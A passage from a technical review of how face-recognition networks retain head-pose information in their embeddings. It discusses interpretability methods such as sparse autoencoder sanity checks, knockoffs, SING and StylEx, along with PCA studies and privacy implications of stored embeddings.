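Suppose a dictionary has 8,192 independent features, none related to yaw, and an investigator tests them on 1,000 photographs. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, about 410 will appear to correlate with yaw, the strongest at about 0.13. With 100,000 photographs, the strongest chance correlation falls to about 0.013.

An untrained dictionary of random directions can also contain a weak "yaw feature" by luck, and testing on more photographs would not remove it. If yaw follows a single direction that accounts for 0.2 per cent of the embedding's variance, and everything else is spread evenly over 512 dimensions, that direction would have a correlation of about 0.7 with yaw. Among 8,192 random directions, the closest to it would have a correlation of about 0.18 with yaw. This correlation is real, so it would persist in any number of photographs.

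Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well such dictionaries do. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from language models, along with three handicapped versions:

- The frozen decoder keeps its dictionary vectors at their random starting values.
- The soft-frozen decoder may move them, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
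- The frozen encoder keeps random weights for deciding what activates each feature, and learns only the activation thresholds and the dictionary vectors.

The table shows the results for one design on Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how accurately the best single feature predicts a concept, where guessing gives 0.50. Editing measures whether changing the features alters one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without altering other facts.

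| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version also scored nearly as well as the trained one (0.88 against 0.90) on a test of how well a language model could describe its features. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that one can't tell from the usual scores whether an autoencoder has found meaningful features. That seems right, but saying that the baselines "match" the trained version is a little generous, because the paper's headline figures take the best baseline for each measure. The trained version was significantly better in 21 of the 30 probing comparisons and 20 of the 30 editing comparisons.

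They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, four designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence for any particular feature. The recovered directions were almost all among the most common, which is mildly encouraging for yaw, since turned heads are common.

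All the experiments with scores used language models. For images, the researchers only compared pictures that activated trained and random features in CLIP. Some trained features were clearer at two of the four layers, but many at the other two were ambiguous. For a face network, one could train the three baselines on the same embeddings, pick the best yaw feature from each, and measure how much better the candidate performs.

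A different tool limits the share of false finds. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a method called knockoffs to a language model's features for positive and negative film reviews. It creates a fake copy of every feature, with the same correlations to the other features but no link of its own to the label. A regression then receives both sets, and each feature's score is

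$$Q_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight on the real feature and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight on its copy. An irrelevant feature is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of features below $-t$ therefore estimates how many of those above $t$ are false, and the method chooses the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:Q_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:Q_j\ge t\}}\le q.$$

With $q=0.1$, the method kept 129 of the 512 most active features. It guarantees that false finds make up at most 10 per cent of the kept features on average over repeated experiments, but this set of 129 may contain more. The guarantee also depends on how well the copies imitate the real features. Enkhbayar made the copies from a bell-curve model, which suits sparse activations poorly because they are often exactly zero. A rejected feature may still be relevant, so the rejections do not establish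 the paper's claim that 75 per cent of the features carry no signal.

The same procedure would work for yaw with a linear regression, but it controls only for chance, so a blur feature that varies with yaw could pass. If there is only one candidate feature, it is simpler to choose it using one group of people and test it once on another.

Once the investigator suspects yaw and has labels for it, the candidate feature should be compared with an ordinary probe. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. They cite an evaluation on 113 text-classification tasks in which classifiers using autoencoder features did no better than those using the original activations. If a linear probe explains 50 per cent of the variance in yaw and the candidate feature explains 10 per cent, the feature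 is at most part of how the network encodes yaw.

### When the decoder turns the head

A decoder fills in whatever an embedding leaves open with what was common in its training photographs. If people in baseball caps often appear side-on in those photographs, strengthening a cap feature may turn the decoded head. A decoder can also hide a real effect. *Explaining in Style* (2021) reports that an image generator trained without reference to a classifier of retinal disease produced only retinas that the classifier classified as healthy.

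Todorov and colleagues checked some of their edits with a second decoder, which helps, though two decoders trained on similar photographs may have the same bias. Decoding random shifts of the same length is also useful, because if those turn the head too, the decoder is probably responsible. Passing the decoded face back through the face network shows whether the feature changed as intended.

Yadid and colleagues took two further precautions in their work on object classifiers. Their image generator starts from random noise, so they used the same noise for every picture to make the feature the only source of differences. They also treated the pictures as illustrations and based their numerical claims on class scores and CLIP embeddings.

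### Removing and steering a direction

Suppose the candidate passes these tests and really is pose. To find out whether a decision depends on it, one can remove its direction $v$ or shift embeddings along it:

$$z_{\text{removed}}=z-v\,v^{\top}(z-\mu),\qquad z_{\text{steered}}=z+\alpha v.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average embedding, so removal gives every photograph the same value along $v$. The step $\alpha$ should be no larger than the shift that a real turn of the head causes, because a larger step may create embeddings that no photograph would produce.

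For example, suppose each embedding has length one and consists of an identity part of length 0.8, a yaw part of length 0.3 and other variation, all at right angles. The other variation is unrelated between photographs, and the average embedding is zero. Two photographs of one person facing opposite ways have a cosine of $0.64-0.09=0.55$. Removing yaw raises it to $0.64/0.91\approx0.70$. For two strangers with unrelated identity parts who face the same way, removing yaw lowers the cosine from 0.09 to zero. Yaw therefore influences matching in this example, but as a nuisance.

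There are three possible outcomes when one removes a yaw direction from real embeddings:

- Matching across poses improves. Yaw was interfering, as in the example.
- Matching gets worse. The direction probably also carries information about identity, since only a cosine follows the embedding and it has no way to correct for pose. If the removal takes place in a middle layer and harms only turned faces, the later layers may have been using yaw to correct for the turn.
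- Nothing changes. Either the decision doesn't depend on yaw, or yaw is also present along other directions.

Fitting a new yaw probe after the removal helps to interpret the last result. If the probe still works, yaw remains elsewhere in the embedding. Yadid and colleagues describe an earlier method by Ravfogel and colleagues that handles this by repeatedly fitting a linear classifier for the attribute and removing the direction that the classifier uses. Each round may also remove other information, so the fair comparison is with removing the same number of random directions with the same variance.

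Steering also needs a random baseline, because almost any shift in a face network changes some class scores. With ArcFace's scale of 64, a shift of 0.3 in a random direction typically changes the difference between two people's scores by about 1.2. By comparison, when a photograph has a cosine of 0.8 with its correct centre, the correct person's score is more than 30 above everyone else's. A yaw direction would have to change the scores far more than a random one to show that the classifier depends on it.

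### Features that are kept but ignored

Yadid and colleagues developed SING to show what an object classifier's features contain that its output layer can't use. The method splits the output layer's matrix $W$ by singular value decomposition:

$$W=U\Sigma V^{\top},\qquad V=[\,V_p\;\;V_n\,].$$

The columns of $V$ are directions in feature space at right angles to one another. Each has a singular value in $\Sigma$, which gives how strongly a shift along that direction changes the class scores. The directions in $V_n$ make up the null space. SING removes this part of a feature vector $f$:

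$$\tilde f=f-V_nV_n^{\top}f,\qquad W\tilde f=Wf.$$

The two vectors receive identical class scores, so any difference in their content is something the output layer ignores.

To put that difference into words, the researchers trained a linear map $T$ from each classifier's features to CLIP's image embeddings. On 2,000 validation images the translated features had an average cosine of 0.89 with the true CLIP embeddings. Nonlinear maps reached at most 0.90. SING then computes two angles, where $e$ is CLIP's embedding of a phrase such as "an image of a jellyfish":

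$$\mathrm{AS}=\angle\big(T(f),e\big)-\angle\big(T(\tilde f),e\big),\qquad \mathrm{IS}=\angle\big(T(f),T(\tilde f)\big).$$

The attribute score, AS, measures how far the removal moves the image towards or away from the phrase. The image score, IS, measures how much the image changes overall. When the phrase names the correct class, a good classifier should have a high IS and an AS near zero, because it can ignore a background but shouldn't ignore the features that identify a jellyfish.

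They compared five ImageNet classifiers: ResNet50, ResNext101, EfficientNet, BiTResNet and DinoViT, a transformer pretrained on unlabeled images. DinoViT had the highest ratio of IS to AS and ResNext101 the lowest. For most classes, removing the null-space part changed DinoViT's AS by less than one degree. The changes for ResNet50 were larger and varied more across classes, especially for porcupines and sports cars.

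In another test, the researchers steered features of sports cars towards "an image of a jellyfish" while staying inside the null space. They chose the step so that IS was 40 degrees for every network. AS was then 12.04 degrees for ResNet50, 5.0 for DinoViT, and between 9.19 and 12.38 for the other three. So an investigator could make ResNet50's features considerably more similar to a jellyfish, as measured by CLIP, without changing any class score.

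In one control, random shifts of the same length as the null-space shifts noticeably changed the class scores. In another, replacing CLIP with a second vision-language model, EVA02, did not change the order of the five networks.

In the comparison with ResNet50, however, DinoViT's low score may partly reflect the width of its last layer. ResNet50's null space has at least 1,048 dimensions, but DinoViT's is guaranteed only 24 because its features have only 1,024 numbers. A smaller null space has fewer directions that could lead towards a jellyfish.

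SING studied objects, not faces, and didn't measure pose. It mentions pose only as an example of the variation a classifier should tolerate and of the visible changes that larger angles produce. The method can't be applied unchanged to a typical face network, because the null space of that network's output layer contains only the zero vector.

The singular values are still useful there, because they show which directions the class scores respond to only weakly. Let $\bar W$ be the output layer after subtracting its average row, since adding the same amount to everyone's score changes no probability. For a unit direction $v$ in a 512-number embedding, one can compute

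$$r(v)=\frac{512\,\lVert\bar W v\rVert^2}{\lVert\bar W\rVert_F^2},$$

where $\lVert\bar W\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $\bar W$. The average of $r$ over all directions is 1. A yaw direction with a value near zero would be one that the class scores almost ignore. If pose survives because it varies along directions that don't lead towards other people's centres, its value should be well below 1. The test needs no photographs beyond those used to find $v$. It says nothing about matching, though, which doesn't use class scores.

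### Features that change the answer

*Explaining in Style* takes the opposite approach with StylEx, a method that looks for visible attributes that change a classifier's output. The researchers train an image generator to rebuild photographs from a list of "style" numbers, and penalise it if the classifier judges the rebuilt picture differently from the original. They then raise and lower each style number in turn, run the classifier on the new pictures, and keep the number with the largest average effect on the score for the chosen class. They set aside the photographs that this change explains and repeat the search on the rest.

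Two of the classifiers judged perceived age and perceived gender from photographs of faces. Changing up to ten attributes reversed the age classifier's decision for 93.9 per cent of photographs and the gender classifier's for 83.2 per cent. In a user study, everyone who described the strongest age attribute used the word "glasses". Including the classifier in the generator's training made almost no difference for faces, since the figures were 93.0 and 82.7 per cent without it. For retinal images, it raised the share of reversed decisions from zero to 100 per cent.

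StylEx keeps only attributes that change the classifier's output, while the part that SING removes can't affect the class scores. Yaw may or may not affect the output of a face-recognition network, and results from age and gender classifiers don't settle the question.

Applying StylEx to face matching would take some care. Its search discards any style number that makes the chosen class more likely whether it is raised or lowered. If two frontal photographs match, turning one head left or right makes a non-match more likely, so the search would probably discard yaw. And since StylEx edits the picture, it tests whether the whole network responds to a turned head, not whether a particular direction in the embedding is responsible.

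One can test the direction by combining the two kinds of change. Turn the head in the picture, compute the new embedding $z_2$, and reset only its yaw component to the value in the original embedding $z_1$:

$$z_2'=z_2+v\,v^{\top}(z_1-z_2).$$

If this restores most of the lost similarity to a reference photograph, and a random direction doesn't, the yaw direction carried the effect.

### A worked example

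Suppose a dictionary of 8,192 features contains one that seems to respond to heads turned left. If tests gave the invented results below, it would be a pose feature that interferes with matching but has little effect on the class scores.

| Test | Invented result | Conclusion | Result that would change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with leftward yaw in new people | 0.55, against 0.18 for the best feature in a random dictionary | The match is not luck | Both near 0.18 |
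| Rendered faces with only yaw changed | Activation rises from 10 to 60 degrees left | It responds to the turn itself | No response: suspect blur, the camera or the rendering |
| Frontal faces with added blur | No activation | It is not image quality | Activation rises with blur |
| Mirrored photographs | Active on the original, inactive on the mirror image | It follows the direction of the turn | Active on both: absolute yaw or image quality |
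| Two decoders, with random shifts for comparison | The head turns left in both, but not for random shifts | The turn is not one decoder's habit | Random shifts also turn the head |
| Removal, then matching frontal to left-turned photographs | Missed matches fall from 4.0 to 3.2 per cent; removing a random direction leaves 4.0 | Yaw was interfering with matching | No change, and a new probe can't read leftward yaw: matching doesn't depend on it |
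| Steering, then comparing class scores | The change is no larger than for a random direction | The class scores barely depend on it | A much larger change: the class scores do depend on it |

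## What does retained pose reveal about how networks represent faces?

Retained pose suggests that a face network recognises people across poses without needing to erase pose, mainly by keeping the effect of pose small and largely away from the directions that separate people. This would explain why yaw can be easy to read from the embeddings of accurate face networks. It also means that a stored embedding contains information about more than identity.

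### People far apart, poses close together

In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018) controlled pose and lighting exactly by rendering laser scans of 140 heads. They rendered each head at yaws of 0, 20, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, both in ambient light and under a spotlight. They passed the 1,400 images through a ResNet-101 trained to identify 58,020 people, then used t-SNE to map its 512-dimensional embeddings in two dimensions.

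The map was hierarchical. Men and women occupied separate regions, and each person's pictures formed a cluster within one of them. Each cluster split in two by lighting, and the five viewpoints lay in order of yaw within each half.

A linear probe on the full embeddings predicted yaw with an average error of 6.34 degrees for people it was not fitted on. Always guessing the middle of the five yaws, 30 degrees, would give an average error of 17 degrees, so the probe removed nearly two thirds of the error. A linear classifier also identified the lighting correctly in 95.21 per cent of pictures. Since both worked on new people, different people's clusters must have a similar internal arrangement.

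The order of the levels may partly depend on the choice of pictures. Lighting took two very different values, which tends to produce two groups, while yaw changed in steps of 10 to 20 degrees. If the pictures had included full profiles, viewpoint might have split the clusters first, since Colón and colleagues found that an actor's profiles formed a separate group. Expression, age and image quality also stayed constant, but they vary in ordinary photographs and would disrupt the sequence of viewpoints.

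Leroy and colleagues measured the size of these clusters on real photographs from LFW. In an ArcFace network, the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) was 0.290 between photographs of the same person and 0.996 between photographs of different people, so two strangers' embeddings are almost at right angles on average. If the embeddings of one person's photographs scatter independently around a centre, a distance of 0.290 means each is about 33 degrees from it, close enough that ArcFace's training loss is near zero.

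For embeddings of length one, cosine distance is half the squared distance, so these distances also give the variance, which is 0.290 within a person and roughly 0.996 in total. About 29 per cent of the variance therefore lies within people and 71 per cent between them. The between-person share is close to the 69.1 per cent that Parde and colleagues attributed to identity in a typical unit of another network. In that network, viewpoint explained 0.2 per cent, less than a hundredth of the variance that identity left unexplained. The viewpoint figure counts only how far a head is turned, not which way, and only the part of the shift that people share. Even so, most of the variation among a person's photographs seems to come from something other than a shared effect of pose.

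Hill and colleagues also varied the strength of identity by morphing each head towards the average face, keeping 75, 50 or 25 per cent of what made it distinctive, and by exaggerating it into a caricature at 125 per cent. At full strength the network separated people almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 1.000. At 25 per cent the area fell to 0.735, and the faces formed mixed clusters of different people who shared a viewpoint, lighting and sex. Caricatures sat near the centre of their own person's cluster.

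A simple model gives the same pattern. Suppose the identity part of an embedding has length 0.8, different people's identity parts are at right angles, and turning the head from one side to the other moves the embedding by 0.6. Two strangers in the same pose are then $0.8\sqrt2\approx1.13$ apart, which is more than 0.6, so each photograph's nearest neighbours show the same person. Reducing the identity part to a quarter of its length cuts the distance between strangers to 0.28, so the nearest neighbours share a pose instead. On this account, pose barely affects the choice between people because the identity part is so much larger.

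Leroy and colleagues found a related pattern among the 40 CelebA attributes. In five face networks, they compared distances between people who shared an attribute with distances between people who did not. The attributes that affected these distances most tended to be ones that stay constant for a person, such as sex, rather than ones that change between photographs, such as smiling. The more an attribute varied within people, the less it tended to affect the distances, with a rank correlation between −0.57 and −0.66 depending on the network. CelebA has no label for pose, but pose also changes between photographs, so one would expect it to have little effect on how people's clusters lie relative to each other.

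### Does pose move embeddings in a steady direction?

Leroy and colleagues also asked how consistently an attribute moves the embeddings of a single person. Take $K$ embeddings of one person, and let $v_k$ be the direction, scaled to length one, in which embedding $k$ moves when the attribute changes slightly. The invariance energy that they propose is then

$$\text{energy}=1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|N_k|}\sum_{l\in N_k}v_k^{\top}v_l,$$

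where $N_k$ is the set of that person's embeddings within a chosen distance of embedding $k$, and $|N_k|$ is their number. The formula averages the cosine between the directions in which nearby embeddings move, and subtracts the result from one. The energy is 0 if all neighbours move the same way, and 1 if they move at right angles on average.

The name comes from the idea that a network becomes invariant to an attribute by folding the space, like crumpling a sheet of paper. Neighbouring embeddings then move in unrelated directions when the attribute changes, so the energy is high. Leroy and colleagues tested this on a small network that sorted points into three groups using six input features, only two of which were useful. The four useless features had clearly higher energies than the two useful ones.

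For faces, the researchers used GAN-Control, an image generator with separate controls for attributes such as head angle, age and illumination. They created pictures of 40 artificial people, turned each head between −45 and +45 degrees, and varied seven other attributes. Head angle and age had the lowest energies in FaceNet, ArcFace and AdaFace, while contrast and illumination had the highest. The paper charts the energies without listing their values, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps.

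Based on the small network, one would have expected head angle to have a high energy, because it doesn't help tell people apart. Leroy and colleagues suggest that face networks filter out complex changes less thoroughly than simple ones such as brightness.

But the formula scales every movement to length one, so a low energy doesn't mean that turning the head moves the embedding far. Suppose that turning the head by 40 degrees always shifts the embedding by 0.01 in the same direction, while a change of lighting shifts it by 0.5 in a direction that differs from picture to picture. Head angle would have an energy of 0 and lighting an energy near 1, although lighting moves the embedding 50 times as far.

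The energy is therefore more informative about how readable an attribute is than about how much it disturbs recognition. A linear probe needs a steady direction, and the low energy for head angle suggests that one exists within each person's cluster. It doesn't show that different people share that direction, because the calculation doesn't compare people with each other. The difference between distance and direction may also explain why lighting split the clusters in Hill and colleagues' study, while Leroy and colleagues found it to be among the attributes to which networks are most invariant. The two studies also used different networks and kinds of lighting.

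To test the measure, Leroy and colleagues fine-tuned an ArcFace and an AdaFace network for each of the eight attributes, using pictures of 10,000 artificial people in which only that attribute varied. Each attribute, including head angle, had its highest energy in the networks fine-tuned on it, so the measure responds to training against pose. However, the same generator supplied the pictures for training and testing, and the ArcFace network fine-tuned on head angle became worse at recognising real people in CelebA. The researchers didn't fit a yaw probe before and after fine-tuning, so we don't know whether yaw became harder to read.

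### Directions across many units

A low-energy direction doesn't have to match any single unit. In their 2020 experiment, Parde and colleagues ran PCA on the embeddings of 22,000 photographs and measured what each component encoded. They returned to the subject in *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes* (Parde, Colón and colleagues, 2021).

Most identity information was in the first 150 or so of the 512 principal components. The directions for sex aligned mainly with components 150 to 200, although sex also strongly affected components 2 to 10. Viewpoint was mainly beyond component 200, with its strongest effects between about 220 and 230. A researcher who inspected only the first few components of plain PCA would have missed pose in this network, which is a good reason to subtract each person's average embedding before running PCA.

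Single units showed no such division. Each of the 512 units overlapped about equally with the components for identity, sex and viewpoint. This is expected because training doesn't favour any particular set of axes. Someone recording from one unit at a time would see little effect of viewpoint and might conclude that the network doesn't encode it, even though a probe on all the units can decode it.

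Parde and colleagues measured the share of each component's own variance that viewpoint explains. Viewpoint is easiest to read from the components with the highest shares, but a turning head may move the embedding more along other components. For example, if component 1 has a variance of 100 and viewpoint explains 1 per cent of it, viewpoint contributes 1. If component 225 has a variance of 1 and viewpoint explains 20 per cent, viewpoint contributes only 0.2.

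They also compared the components with the weights of a regression that predicts yaw. Those weights are larger for components with little other variation, so they have a similar bias. Averaging the embeddings at each yaw and subtracting the frontal average, as Plesh and colleagues did, would show directly how yaw shifts the embeddings.

### Does a better recogniser keep less pose?

If pose interferes with recognition, the best networks should retain the least of it. *PoseFace* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tried to improve recognition by removing pose during training. The paper notes that faces turned more than 60 degrees make up only 0.19 per cent of MS1MV2, a common training dataset, so an ordinary network has few examples to learn from.

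Their method adds two linear maps to the main network's features $F_b$. One map, $W_P$, produces a pose feature, and the other, $W_I$, produces an identity feature that a further layer refines for recognition. A separate network compresses the positions of 14 facial landmarks into a short code, and training pushes the pose feature to match this code. It also penalises overlap between the two maps by pushing towards

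$$\lVert \widetilde W_I^{\top}\widetilde W_P\rVert_F=0,$$

where the tilde means that every column has length one. When this holds, the two maps read from directions at right angles to each other. The method also gives turned faces a larger ArcFace margin.

Meng and colleagues tested both changes on Multi-PIE by matching turned faces to a frontal photograph. These are the percentages of faces for which the best match was the right person:

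| Training | 90° | 60° | 15° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArcFace | 81.68 | 92.75 | 99.37 |
| With larger margins for turned faces | 85.37 | 95.40 | 99.77 |
| With pose separation | 87.87 | 97.75 | 99.99 |
| With both | 90.58 | 98.55 | 100 |

The gains were largest for profiles, as expected if pose had been interfering. They were much smaller on less controlled photographs. On CPLFW, a collection of matching pairs with large pose differences, accuracy rose from 88.10 to 88.65 per cent, with a standard deviation of nearly 2 points across the ten test folds.

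The gain seems to come more from the separation penalty than from the additional landmark supervision. On IJB-C, at a threshold that accepts one in 10,000 pairs of strangers, plain ArcFace accepted 94.35 per cent of matching pairs. Learning the landmark code raised this to 94.45 per cent, and adding the penalty raised it to 95.05. When the researchers replaced the code with raw landmark positions, adding the penalty lowered the result by about one point. They think this happened because the pose feature then absorbed some identity information, which the penalty kept out of the identity feature.

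These results don't establish that the final embedding contains less pose. As evidence of separation, Meng and colleagues report that the largest inner product between identity and pose features fell from 0.081 to 0.000009 in a sample of ten images. But two maps at right angles can both depend on yaw. Suppose the first number in $F_b$ is yaw and the second is nose length plus half the yaw. A pose map that uses only the first number and an identity map that uses only the second are at right angles, yet the identity feature still rises with yaw. A new yaw probe on the final embedding would show whether it contains less pose, but the paper does not report one.

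Metz and colleagues tested their four body-recognition networks for viewpoint information by fitting a logistic regression to each network's embeddings to predict whether a person was walking towards the camera or across its view. This worked for all four networks. The stronger networks seemed to retain more information about both viewpoint and sex, which the researchers call paradoxical.

Four networks are too few to establish a trend, since two rankings of four would agree perfectly by chance once in 24 times. The two stronger networks were also transformers that received larger images and additional training, while the two weaker ones were both based on ResNet-50, so any of these differences could explain the result. The researchers also split the viewpoint data by image. Because the images came from videos of 94 people, the probe was probably fitted on frames of the same people that were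 almost identical to the test frames.

Hill and colleagues made a similar comparison for faces, with the data split by person. Their second network, which had an embedding of 320 numbers, was slightly less accurate than the first at identification. Its yaw error was also larger, at 7.28 degrees compared with 6.34, but it did better on lighting, at 97.44 per cent compared with 95.21. The table shows all four comparisons.

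| Study | Better recogniser | Pose information in the better recogniser | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hill and colleagues | ResNet-101 | More readable | Its embedding is also longer |
| Metz and colleagues | The two transformers | Apparently more readable | Design, image size and training differ |
| Leroy and colleagues | ArcFace and AdaFace, compared with FaceNet | Higher energy, so a less steady direction | Energy is not a probe, and it ignores distance |
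| Meng and colleagues | ArcFace with pose separation | Not measured | The penalty doesn't guarantee removal |

Other evidence suggests that better recognisers encode less pose. As Dhar and colleagues trained their networks, yaw became harder to decode from them, and Terhörst and colleagues found most other attributes harder to predict from ArcFace than from FaceNet.

### Readable but out of the way

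These findings need not conflict, because a network can make pose interfere less with identification in two ways. It can shrink the shift that a turning head causes in its representation of a face, which makes pose harder for a probe to detect, or it can move that shift to a direction along which people hardly differ, which makes pose easier to detect.

Suppose a probe reads a single direction. If yaw typically shifts embeddings along it by $s$, and everything else, including identity, varies along it by $n$, the probe explains a share of the variance in yaw equal to

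$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+n^2}.$$

The following figures are invented:

| Network | Shift from yaw, $s$ | Other variation, $n$ | Yaw variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yaw shares a direction with identity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Same direction, smaller shift | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.2% |
| Same shift, quieter direction | 0.10 | 0.03 | 92% |

Recognition should improve if turning the head hardly shifts the embedding, or if the shift lies in a direction along which people differ little. In the second case, the embedding moves as far as before, but the movement no longer makes one person resemble another. A pose probe does much worse after the first change and much better after the second. A better recogniser can therefore have either more or less readable pose, so a probe's error doesn't measure how much pose disturbs recognition.

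The results of Parde and colleagues fit the second change, since viewpoint was easiest to read from components that contained little identity information. The body networks also offer some support. Removing their leading components generally helped the weaker networks more, perhaps because the stronger ones had already moved more of the irrelevant variation out of those components. But the weaker networks also had more room for improvement, and the irrelevant variation may not have been viewpoint.

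Earlier work on faces also suggests that giving pose separate features can work better than suppressing it directly. In *Reconstruction-Based Disentanglement for Pose-invariant Face Recognition*, Peng, Yu and colleagues (2017) noted that VGGFace embedded Multi-PIE photographs of the same person far apart when the poses differed. They trained a network with separate identity and non-identity features, and required the identity feature of a turned face, combined with the non-identity feature of a frontal one, to reproduce the full embedding of the frontal face. They report that simply forcing the two identity features to be similar worked less well for large poses.

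A direct test would take many face networks and measure three things on the same photographs of new people: the error of a yaw probe, the distance that a given turn moves the embedding, and how much people differ along the direction of that movement. If $v$ is that direction, scaled to length one, and $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of people's average embeddings, the last quantity for a 512-number embedding is

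$$q(v)=\frac{512\,v^{\top}\Sigma_B v}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B)}.$$

The average of $q$ over all directions is 1. If better recognisers encode pose along directions in which people's averages differ little, $q$ should fall as accuracy rises, even where yaw remains easy to read. If they mainly reduce the effect of pose on the features, the distance should fall instead. The person averages should come from photographs with similar ranges of yaw, because otherwise differences in how people are photographed would raise $q$.

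### Human and macaque face areas

In *Convergent evolution of face spaces across human face-selective neuronal groups*, Grossman, Gaziv and colleagues (2019) found that human face areas resemble the middle of a face network more than its top. They recorded from 96 face-selective sites in the brains of 33 patients and compared how differently each pair of faces activated these sites with how differently it activated each layer of VGGFace. Only intermediate layers matched, and those layers were still sensitive to viewpoint. The match largely disappeared when the researchers gave the network profile views of the same people, but the patients saw only the original pictures, so this doesn't show how their brains would respond to a turned head. The patients were also watching for repeated pictures, not trying to identify anyone, which may have favoured a match with layers that encode how a picture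 looks. A network trained on objects matched about as well, so the resemblance doesn't depend on identity training. In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) compared a face network with recordings from single neurons in monkeys and humans, and found that units and neurons represent facial features in similar ways. This similarity is broad, and doesn't show that brains and face networks separate pose from identity in the same way.

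### What a stored embedding gives away

A stored embedding can reveal sex, glasses or approximate yaw without the original photograph. Anyone who can run the same network can compute embeddings for photographs with known attributes, fit a probe to predict those attributes, and apply it to the stored embedding.

Yaw alone is rarely sensitive, but it can reveal something about where an image came from. A frontal face is consistent with a passport photograph, while a steep downward view of a turned head suggests a ceiling camera. Metz and colleagues found more direct evidence when they predicted which of three image collections a picture came from, using body embeddings of people the classifier had not seen. They don't know which properties of the images made this possible. They suggest that such predictions could help investigators trace images, and warn that information in body embeddings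 may also create security risks.

Attribute suppression aims to remove such information while preserving recognition. The methods of Meng and colleagues and of Peng, Yu and colleagues were instead meant to make recognition more accurate across poses. Their gains show that training against pose need not harm recognition, but they don't show that it prevents someone from recovering pose. Leroy and colleagues' fine-tuning made the effect of head angle less consistent, but they didn't test whether someone could still recover the angle.

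The PCA results suggest that, in the network Parde and colleagues studied, keeping only the first 150 components would remove much of the readable viewpoint information and preserve most of the identity information. Sex would probably remain readable, because components 2 to 10 encode it. The researchers did not test this as a way to protect privacy, and small losses of identity information could matter in a system that has to keep false matches very rare.

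Removing a single yaw direction would protect less well, because pose can follow a curve through the embedding space and so remain readable along other directions.

Showing that suppression works requires fitting new linear and nonlinear probes to the suppressed embeddings, since an attacker could do the same. It also requires measuring matching accuracy at the threshold the system uses. Suppression has to happen before storage, since it can't protect anyone if the operator also keeps the original embeddings or photographs.
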